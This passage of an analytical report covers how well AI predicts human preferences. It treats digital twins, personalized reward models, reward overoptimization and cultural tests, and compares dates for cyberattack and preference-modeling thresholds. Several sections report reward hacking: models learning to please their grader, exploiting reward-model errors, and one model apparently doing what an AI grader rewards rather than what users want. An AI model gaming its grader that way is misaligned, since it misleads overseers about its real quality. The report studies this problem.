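| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers, rather than only demographics, improved accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

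Correlation can also improve when accuracy does not. Peng, Gui and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might predict 3 for both, while twins predict 3 and 5. Each method is off by one point per person, but only the twins put them in the right order. A company deciding whom to contact first may need only the order, but an assistant choosing how much to spend on someone's behalf needs accurate values.

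Studies calculate correlation in different ways, so their figures are not always comparable. Park's original study calculated it across questions for each person, which gave a much higher figure. If most people love their families and dislike paying taxes, a model that predicts those answers for everyone will match nearly everyone fairly well across those questions. The Columbia researchers calculated it across people for each question, which is a fairer test of whether a model can tell individuals apart.

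### Why the two projects disagree

The revised interview study suggests that simulations can do better than the Columbia twins. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those of a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched the person's answers 61% of the time and the generic simulation's 75% of the time. So with enough information, Opus 5.5 does seem to move from its default picture of a person toward the actual person.

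The newer model may explain part of this. But Peng, Gui and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, and none of their setups got the correlation above 0.232. How closely the questions resemble what people had already discussed probably matters more. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, which had also come up in people's interviews or in other parts of the survey. By the researchers' count, participants stated the answer in their interviews for about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. The Columbia studies often used new materials, and a person's politics or personality does little to predict how they will rate an unfamiliar story. Running Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions would help separate the two explanations.

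Chiron's results also suggest that familiarity with the kind of data improves prediction. Ye and colleagues tested it on people who were not in its training data, across 29 kinds of questionnaire and personal writing. It correctly predicted 50% of the withheld answers on average, compared with 39% to 42% for the three frontier models. On the kinds of data it was trained on, it was about 10 percentage points ahead of the best other model. On four kinds it was not trained on, its accuracy fell to 39%, and its lead to 2 points.

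Predicting how a person will change is even harder. Ziems and colleagues gave models a person's answers from earlier rounds of a survey that began in 1986 and had them predict that person's answers in 2019. The best model got 65% right, and the researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing. A model that describes someone well today could still be poor at predicting what that person will want in eight years.

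The twins predicted average answers slightly better than the low correlations suggest. Peng, Gui and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers. That may be enough for a rough first look at a question, but a small poll would be better.

### Learning one user's taste from a few comparisons

A chatbot rarely has a two-hour interview with a user or 500 of their survey answers. It may have only a few examples of the user preferring one response to another. Training a separate reward model on so little data works badly, and using one model for everybody ignores that user's individual preferences.

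Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, take a middle course. They assume that everyone's taste is a different mixture of the same few ingredients. A model first learns the ingredients from many users. For a new user it then has to learn only the weights:

user's score = weight 1 × ingredient 1 + weight 2 × ingredient 2 + …

Suppose the ingredients are brevity and warmth, and response A is one point briefer than response B but one point less warm. A user with weights of 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth scores A one point higher than B, so the usual formula gives them a 73% chance of preferring A. A user with the weights reversed has a 27% chance. In practice, the ingredients are learned from the data and have no names, and using more than six improved performance only slightly.

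The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, it ranked that user's preferences 10% to 15% better than a single reward model for everyone. Responses chosen using the method beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten, compared with 62% for responses based on instructions the users had written for the chatbot themselves. The model learned as much from 15 comparisons chosen to be informative as from more than 40 random ones.

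Reward models generally predicted preferences better when they were larger or had trained on more data. The gap between larger and smaller models shrank as the training data grew, much as it did in Suh and colleagues' survey experiments. For this task too, data about people seems to be scarcer than computing power.

Most of these PRISM preferences came from language models, not people. The method needs many users' opinions of the same responses, but the original users had rated different conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users and fill in the missing judgments. The method may therefore have partly learned the differences between simulated people, and the digital-twin results show that AI-simulated people tend to be too alike and too close to their demographic stereotypes.

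In a small test with real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons so the model could learn their tastes, then 15 more to test it. They preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). In a test with simulated users and the same set of ingredients, the figure was 83% after 10 answers and 85% after 20. The setups differ somewhat, but real users were probably harder to please because their tastes are less simple than preferences such as "likes short answers" and "prefers a formal tone".

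The newer Personalized RewardBench results also suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding out what the person wants. Asking a few good questions may help a system more than using a bigger model.

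## Testing preference models under optimization and on unfamiliar cases

The tests in the last two sections use questions and answers that nobody chose with the model's weaknesses in mind. In practice, developers use a reward model to guide another system, which searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. Those answers aren't a fair sample, because they include both answers that people like and answers that the reward model overrates.

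Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to one kind of bad answer, which a language model writes once in 1,000 tries. The flaw would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary answers. But if a system draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will pick the bad kind about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 draws, that rises to about 63%.

### Best-of-n selection

Drawing several answers and keeping the top-scored one is called best-of-n selection. To test a reward model this way, researchers follow three steps:

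1. A language model writes n answers to the same request.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
3. The researchers measure how good the kept answer really is, using something other than that reward model, and repeat with a larger n.

They also measure how far the selection has moved the system from the original language model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and averages this over the answers the system now gives. For best-of-n it is

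distance = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. To see why, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer survives only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the survivors.

For n = 16, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. It grows slowly, reaching 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

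### Where the curve peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as the distance grows. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

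The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is what researchers mean by overoptimization. If d is the square root of the distance, the gain in gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that d, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

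Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, though n = 16 already gives 79% of the peak gain. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to n of about 200 billion, which is more samples than anyone would draw.

In the experiments, β shrank smoothly as reward models got larger, so larger models withstood more optimization. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also predicted results up to n = 60,000. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of people's.

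Random error can't explain the fall in true quality. If a score equals true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on unusual answers. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which isn't true of very long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to systematic error. They also warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems that deliberately exploit a reward model's errors. This concern has grown with evidence that models can learn to please their grader.

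### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a rule. The "true" preferences again came from a model instead of people. A larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, labeled the comparisons and judged the results.

The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tried each one on 128 new requests, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. With M comparisons and a distance of K from the original model, their theory has the best achievable gain growing roughly as

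√(the smaller of log M and K).

K is the limit when the system searches little. As it searches more, the limit becomes the number of answers the comparisons provide information about, and searching further doesn't help.

The formula's dependence on M fits the data well. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a linear fit explained only 57%. Log M without the square root did almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. By the formula, a 500-fold increase from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would add only about three quarters as much peak gain as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000.

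Even that may overstate the benefit of more comparisons of the same kind, because the gains come from a wider variety of requests as well as from more comparisons. Each request came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two requests and the largest covered 1,000.

The theory also suggests that ten times as much data justifies drawing between 3 and 10 times as many candidates. A developer would still have to find the actual peak, which Aouad and colleagues could do because they had the gold scores.

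Model size didn't change the shape of the curve. On clean labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation at all three sizes. The earlier finding about β and the story-writing study described below are more informative about how much a bigger reward model helps.

The main reason for caution is that the judge is a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the models of about that size described earlier matched only 64% to 69% of Arena votes. A small reward model could help a system score well with the large one even if people liked the results less, and this would count as a success in the experiment.

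### When a more accurate judge gives worse results

Most of the reward-model scores reported so far measure accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether that accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is in training. It compared two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, one that reasons before picking the better of two stories and one that picks immediately. Both learned from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes and matched 79% of held-out votes.

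The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. The researchers then used each judge to train a story-writing model, which repeatedly wrote two stories and learned from the judge's choice. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate judge produced the better writer, according to the gold judge. In five of the eight, the lead was too large to be explained by chance in the matches. Longer training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it less useful for training a writer.

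This doesn't prove that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the gold judge also chooses without reasoning first, so its preferences may resemble those of the judges that do the same. When a different AI model compared the best stories, the side trained without reasoning won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

Also, in one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the writer began with the same line. A regular reader would soon notice this fault, but a judge that sees two stories at a time can't.

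Larger judges did help. For judges that pick immediately, each doubling in size came with a gain of about 136 rating points, enough to win roughly 69% of comparisons scored by the gold judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge improved a 4-billion-parameter writer more than a 4-billion-parameter judge did.

### New topics and long tasks

Unfamiliar cases can also arise without any search, when someone uses a reward model for something new. WorldPM's steady gains at spotting flawed answers are encouraging, but they came on prepared tests and don't show how well the model would perform in a new field.

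*Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to testing that, using a model that predicts whether AI agents' attempts at tasks will succeed. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. Training on attempts by two agents instead of one raised the score on an unfamiliar agent from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the 0.86 for familiar ones. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, however varied its training data was. This is only indirect evidence about preference models, because the model predicts success rather than preference, but it suggests that a reward model could work on text by new writers and still fail on new subjects.

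Preference models are also less accurate on long tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had AI judges and reward models compare records of agents using software tools over many steps. The best of them chose the preferred record 70% of the time on average. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than guessing.

A judge's accuracy on one kind of case was a poor guide to its accuracy on another. GPT-5 was right 85% of the time about which agent had better handled a request that should be refused, but only 46% of the time on the hardest multi-turn plans. Some judges rewarded agents for using tools needlessly, or for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. AI models supplied the preferred answers, although human annotators agreed well with each other on a sample. Most of the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer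 ones may do better.

### Unfamiliar cultures

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n selection to test reward models on social situations in different cultures. In one example, coworkers in Germany give someone a farewell present. The custom is to open it in front of them, but general reward models favored a politely worded suggestion to open it later in private.

The table shows results for some of the models on a benchmark called CultureForest, where higher is better.

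| How the answer was chosen | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| CRISP-RM, trained on cultural situations, 4 billion | 59.5 | 60.2 |

All seven general reward models in the study did worse than a random choice. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score in the comparison described earlier. All seven also did worse with 16 candidates than with 8. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the models were rewarding the wrong thing.

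Most general models beat random choice on the researchers' own benchmark. The same AI model scored that benchmark and the answers CRISP-RM trained on, so CultureForest is the fairer test of whether CRISP-RM works elsewhere. CRISP-RM's lead on CultureForest suggests that the right training data can fix much of this problem, even in a small model.

Performance also varies between cultures. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the same Skywork model scored 78 in German and 68 in Arabic, a difference that an average over all users would not show.

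### Life-and-death choices

The evidence on medical dilemmas comes from chat models that answered questions as if they were study participants. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the same choices between two patients that people had faced. The models mostly sided with the majority on age and drinking, but not on how many relatives depended on the patient. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for everyday dilemmas, where models matched people when people agreed but missed the range of views when people disagreed.

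*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared how much models and people blamed patients for harmful habits and how they decided which patient should get a kidney. On a five-point scale, models rated patients' responsibility for habits such as heavy drinking at 4.43 on average, and people at 4.42. But most people then gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models overwhelmingly chose between the patients at random. Reasoning for longer didn't bring the models' choices closer to people's.

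In the 2025 study, models rarely chose a coin flip when that was an option. The two studies used different models and wording, so we can't tell why the results reversed, but a developer who relied on the first result would have been badly wrong about the second. Neither study asked models to predict what most people would choose. A model that favors a lottery might still know that most people don't, so these results are better evidence about how models would act than about what they can predict.

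### What would show that a preference model is reliable enough

When a preference model is used only to make predictions, such as a city's forecast of opinion on a fare rise, ordinary held-out tests can show whether it is accurate, because nobody is searching for high scores. But an agent might use the model to compare hundreds of plans and carry out the one it expects its owner to like best. For that use, P should depend on how the model performs after the search, and the definition should state how large the search is, because a model that is reliable when picking from 16 plans may be unreliable when picking from 1,000.

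None of the overoptimization experiments described here had people judge the selected answers, and this is the most important missing evidence. People would compare the original model's answers with those selected at n = 4, 16, 64 and so on, and their preference for the selected answers should hold up to at least the largest n used in practice. In the small personalization trial in the previous section, real volunteers preferred the selected responses less often than simulated users did, which suggests why human judgment matters.

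Testers should also leave whole subjects, cultures and task lengths out of the training data, then report the worst result as well as the average. They should check that the model's scores match what a particular user wants. *RMGAP* (2026) provides one such test, with 1,097 cases that each contain four responses in different styles. The preferred response changes with the request, so a reward model that always favors the same style will fail some cases.

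Much of this testing needs relatively little data. Detecting a true preference of 55% over 45% takes about 800 comparisons, so testing five values of n would take about 4,000, far fewer than the 800,000 in the largest set used to further train WorldPM. Ruling out rare disasters is harder. It requires thousands of error-free decisions, which must come from the search itself because a reward model's worst mistakes are most likely to turn up there.

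## Comparing the two thresholds on one timeline

Testers usually measure cyberattack ability in hours of skilled human work and preference modeling in percentages. No formula converts one into the other, and the choice of unit changes how progress looks. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon doubles three times, from one hour to eight, and its success rate follows the S-shaped curve described earlier with b = 1. Its success rate on one-hour tasks then rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. The same improvement looks exponential in hours but appears to slow down in percentages. A cyber time horizon that doubles every few months therefore does not necessarily show faster progress than a two-point gain in a reward model's accuracy.

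*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, gives a more extreme example. If ability were directly proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5. The essay argues that most of the usual measures can be used to rank two models, but none has units of constant size. H and P are dates, so we can put them in order without a common unit of ability.

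### Aligning the thresholds by date

The simplest method is to date each threshold and compare the dates. AI can cross a threshold between tests, so each date is a range, from the release of the last model known to fall short to the release of the first model known to succeed. For example, AISI tested seven models released up to February 2026 on its simulated network attacks, and the best run on one of them, The Last Ones, completed 22 of 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, completed all 32. H for a small undefended network therefore falls between February and April 2026. The harm threshold comes first if the latest possible H is before the earliest possible P. If the ranges overlap, the order is undetermined.

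AISI has reported results on its hardened network, Zero Energy, only for OpenAI models, and it expects to test other companies' models later. Another company's model may have crossed that threshold earlier, so September 2026 is the latest possible date for it.

Testers also count success differently for the two thresholds. One completed attack shows that an attack is possible, so Mythos Preview got credit for finishing 3 of 10 attempts. Preference researchers average over every question, including the ones the model gets wrong. This difference makes H earlier and P later than a single standard would. It may be justified because, as noted earlier, an attacker can retry and an assistant often can't. Still, part of any interval between H and P will come from how success is counted rather than from the models.

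The date of H also depends on who can use the ability. Leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in mid-2026, so H comes later for someone who needs a model without safeguards than it does for the best model in a laboratory. The date of H is also separate from the date of actual harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

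### Testing the same models on both

If a model passes a harm test but fails a preference test, AI can reach the harm threshold without reaching the preference threshold. This comparison doesn't depend on release dates, because the same model takes both tests. If a model passes both tests or neither, the results don't show which threshold is reached first.

Few models have comparable test results for both thresholds, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 does. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. In 59% of cases, it picked the research proposal that an experienced safety researcher preferred, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. This is a small piece of evidence that models reach the harm threshold before the preference threshold, if the latter is set at expert judgment.

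GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the hardened network in every run, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This evidence is informal. It is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback, and it doesn't separate predicting what the user wants from acting on it. Mowshowitz also found the model very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, so it may sometimes predict correctly what the user wants and still do something else.

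Testing the same model for both thresholds can make P appear later than it is. In the interview study, the best predictor of people's survey answers was a smaller model trained on other participants' answers, which would be a poor choice for a cyberattack. P should depend on the best available AI system for predicting people, which may not be a general-purpose model. Cyber testers also try harder to draw out a model's abilities. They give it tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while preference researchers often accept a short answer. A fair comparison would put equal effort into both tests.

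### Aligning by training compute or a general index

One could instead compare the thresholds by how much training computation a model needs to cross each one, but there is almost no evidence for this comparison. The study that most directly measured the effect of computing power on opinion prediction used at most 10^20 operations. Training the earlier example model, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, takes 600 times as many, and companies rarely publish the figures for their leading models.

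Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training. In AISI's range tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special technical skill to get that gain. The same trained model can therefore fall on either side of a harm threshold, depending on how it is used. In preference modeling, a small model trained on survey results predicted group opinion better than a model ten times its size that lacked this training.

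A general capability index avoids the need to know training compute. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Someone could fit this curve to a cyber test and a preference test, then compare the values of C at which models cross the two thresholds.

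Suppose both tests have a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. If the harm threshold is a 30% success rate, models cross it at C = 141.5. If the preference threshold is 95% of the way from guessing to the human ceiling, they cross it at C = 179.4. Since the tests are equally difficult, the 38-point gap comes entirely from the success rates used to define the thresholds.

The gap in points is less trustworthy than the order. According to the essay on measurement, other curves fit benchmark data about as well, and each would space the models differently. The index also rests on skills that are closer to hacking than to predicting people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* lists the benchmarks that contribute most to the main pattern in its data. They cover subjects such as science, mathematics, coding and games, and none tests whether a model can predict what people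 prefer.

For skills like coding, the index agrees with other measures. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely tracked the index until METR's tasks became too easy. Until someone checks whether preference scores also track it, the index can give a rough position for H but not for P.

### Which threshold came first

The table uses the date method, because only that method has enough data for most of the comparisons. The preference thresholds use these standards:

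- For ordinary moral judgment, AI predicts the average rating of everyday behavior better than individual people's own ratings do.
- For a typical rater, it matches the rater's choices as often as another rater would.
- For an individual, it predicts the person's choices about as well as the person's own earlier answers do.
- For expert judgment, it matches an expert's preferences on new questions as often as another expert would.
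- For reliability under optimization, people still prefer the answers it selects after the largest search used in practice.

| Preference threshold | Novice-run attack on weak systems (between 2025 and April 2026) | Small undefended network (February to April 2026) | Hardened network, no live defenders (by September 2026) | Novice completing laboratory work (after August 2025, if at all) | Main reason |
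|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moral judgment (by February 2025) | Preferences first | Preferences first | Preferences first | Preferences first | GPT-4.5 estimated average ratings of everyday behavior more closely than any participant's own ratings |
| Typical rater (probably by May 2025) | Undetermined | Preferences first, probably | Preferences first, probably | Preferences first, probably | A reward model matched 69% of chatbot users' votes |
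| One individual (not by late 2026) | Harm first | Harm first | Harm first | Undetermined | Predictions still fall short of people's own consistency |
| Expert judgment (not by August 2026) | Harm first | Harm first | Harm first, probably | Undetermined | The best model scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for experts |
| Reliability under optimization (no date) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | The main experiments used AI judges instead of people |

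The choice of preference threshold can reverse the answer, whereas the type of cyberattack changes it in only one row. Anyone who claims that AI became dangerous before it could predict what people want therefore needs to specify which people and what the AI must predict.

The typical-rater row is the least secure of the rows that put preference modeling first. The 69% meets the standard only if two chatbot users agree with each other less than 69% of the time. Ten participants in another study repeated their own choices between chatbot answers 68% of the time, and two strangers are unlikely to agree more often than one person repeats a choice. The standard is also low. If P required getting close to the human ceiling, which is probably in the high 70s, no reward model described so far would meet it, and the two network attacks would come first.

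The date range for novice attacks is unusually wide because the evidence for 2025 is weak. In RAND's trial, chatbots from August 2025 gave novices no clear advantage on complete attacks, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. By April 2026, agents could solve all of RAND's challenges from simple instructions.

Ordinary moral judgment comes first in every column because the standard is average accuracy. If the standard allowed only one serious error in 2,000 decisions, the whole row would be undetermined, since 555 everyday scenarios are too few to show that errors are that rare.

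In the individual row, which threshold comes first depends on what AI has to predict. The smaller model in the interview study closed 79% of the gap between guessing the most common survey answer and matching people's own consistency, so it would meet a slightly looser standard for survey answers. For choices involving real money, interviews and survey answers did not improve predictions over demographics. Those choices are closer to what an assistant would make for someone, so the better reading is that the harm threshold comes first.

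The results in the hardened-network column depend on how well defended the network must be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists limits of the test beyond the missing security team and the accidental foothold. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security patches. The models also had one narrow goal, recovering the stored form of an administrator's password. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. If the harm threshold requires attacking such targets successfully, or evading a live security team, H has no date and the two "harm first" cells in that column become undetermined.

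The comparison between expert judgment and the hardened network is a "probably" for a different reason. The research-proposal test covered 19 models from August 2026 or earlier, so it did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Astra could in principle have crossed both thresholds at once, but only by closing a 17-point gap that no earlier model had come near closing.

The laboratory column has no end date because nobody has repeated the 2025 trial with newer models, and benchmark scores can't fill the gap.

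### An extrapolation that missed by almost two years

It is tempting to fill in the missing dates by extending trend lines. AISI's own figures provide a test of how well this works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, for The Last Ones. That is 75 times as long, which takes about 6.2 doublings:

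log₂(1,200 / 16) × 4.7 months ≈ 29 months.

The trend therefore implied a date of early 2028. Mythos Preview completed the attack in April 2026, a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5's release, so the forecast was about 23 months too late. Using AISI's older doubling time of eight months, the forecast would have been about 50 months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but much of the error comes from using it to predict something it doesn't measure.

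The success rates differ, to begin with. The 16 minutes refers to tasks that Sonnet 4.5 completes 80% of the time, while Mythos Preview completed the network attack 30% of the time. With b = 1, a model that succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks succeeds on 30% of tasks lasting

16 × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 149 minutes.

Going from 149 minutes to 20 hours takes three doublings, or 14 months, so this change alone removes about 15 months from the forecast. A steeper curve would remove less, about 10 months with b = 1.5.

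The token budgets also differ, with 2.5 million for the horizon and 100 million for the network attack. AISI found that raising the budget to 50 million tokens made frontier horizons about seven times as long, which equals 13 months of progress at this pace. Older models gain less from extra tokens. If Sonnet 4.5's horizon had only tripled, the larger budget would account for about 7 months.

Progress was also faster than the trend. Under the original conditions, the trend implied an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt and within the smaller token limit. At the old pace, even an eight-hour horizon would have taken another 17 months. Part of that lead exists because the trend starts from Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best cyber models when it came out, as AISI noted in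 its study of open-weight models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates a smaller acceleration. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The index includes AISI's network attacks, so it isn't entirely independent evidence.

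| Reason the forecast was late | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Counting 30% success instead of 80% | 10 to 15 months |
| Allowing 100 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | 7 to 13 months |
| Progress faster than the trend | 7 to 17 months |
| Actual error | 23 months |

The effects add up to at least 24 months and possibly 45, which is more than the error. Something must have offset part of them, most likely the fact that attacking a whole network is harder than a narrow task of the same length. Mythos Preview never failed the 12-hour task, but it failed the 20-hour attack seven times in ten, even with 40 times as many tokens. The causes can't be cleanly separated, but the miss is clearly poor evidence that cyber progress became four or five times faster.

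Trend lines for preferences can also mislead. Wang and colleagues got flat results from forum votes, and extending that trend would have predicted no further progress on chatbot users' preferences. But training on comparisons of chatbot answers then improved the same models. The undetermined cells in the table are therefore better left that way until someone runs the tests.

### Why attacks and preferences might scale differently

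The usual explanation is that a model can automatically check whether an attack worked, but not whether a preference judgment is right. A stolen flag or password is either right or wrong, so a developer can let a model practice millions of times and reinforce whatever works. Anthropic notes that for judgments such as which research proposal is better, human opinion has to serve as the correct answer, and people often disagree.

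Cyberattacks and preference modeling differ mainly in what it takes to get new feedback. A computer can check a predicted vote against a recorded vote as easily as it can check a password, but it has no recorded vote to use when the model writes a new answer. Someone has to take the time to judge that answer, whereas a new attack can be tested by running it on a simulated network.

Research tasks provide a partial test. When Sherburn scored AI-designed experiments by their results, the leading models' advantage in computing efficiency doubled about every three months. When Baig and colleagues scored models by whether they preferred the same proposals as researchers, newer models did no better than older ones. The skills aren't identical, but the one with objective feedback that was easy to get improved much faster. The pattern is similar for biological harm. Models soon outscored experts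 on questions with known answers, but the threshold that requires people to spend weeks in a laboratory still has no date.

The cost of feedback doesn't explain everything, however. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models only on forum votes, and the largest one improved at recognizing correct code but not at predicting chatbot users' tastes. The feedback was the same in both cases, but the votes contained more information about correct code than about those tastes.

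Noisy labels are another possible cause. They lower the highest achievable score, so gains look smaller than they are. If we correct for this using the agreement rate assumed earlier for chatbot users, preferences no longer appear to gain less from larger reward models.

Noise in the training data also slows learning. In standard theory, if a share e of labels is wrong at random, a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. With 23% wrong, that is about 3.4 times, or less than two doublings of the dataset. This would delay P but not prevent it. Noise can't explain results that stay flat well below the ceiling, so it seems the weakest of the explanations, at least for typical raters. It matters more when modeling individuals, because there may be only a few noisy choices to learn from.

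Unequal investment is a better-supported explanation. Few companies aim to make models better at cyberattacks, but they spend heavily on coding, and the same skills help with attacks. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Preference modeling also gets plenty of money, but mostly for making one assistant that pleases a typical user. Predicting the preferences of individuals, people from unfamiliar cultures and experts has received less attention.

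If neglect is part of the problem, modest spending should bring large gains, and several results fit that prediction. Training on survey data closed much of the gap in predicting group opinion. A reward model with 4 billion parameters, trained on cultural situations, beat general-purpose reward models many times its size. Spending may also shift toward this problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that there was more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and that upcoming releases would prioritize it. If the next models become much better at working out what users want while their cyber gains stay the same, that would be evidence that preference modeling lagged because of low investment rather than because preferences are inherently difficult to model.

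The effects of investment and easily collected feedback are hard to separate, because companies have good reason to invest where feedback is easy to collect. The evidence fits a combination of the two and gives little support to the idea that human preferences are too complicated for AI to learn.

### Does general capability drive both?

Someone could object that attack skill and preference prediction reflect the same underlying ability and don't need separate explanations, because models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. In a separate analysis, a single dimension captured about half of the variation in scores.

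The correlations are real but have at least two possible causes. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Any two skills that improve over time will be correlated across models, because newer models are better at both, even if different teams improved them using different data.

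A weaker second dimension in the analysis provides some evidence for the contingent view. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were unusually good at working as agents and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was thought to prioritize. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence, and the dimension was only borderline significant. Companies' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports the contingent view, since they would have less reason to buy it if improving one ability automatically improved the rest.

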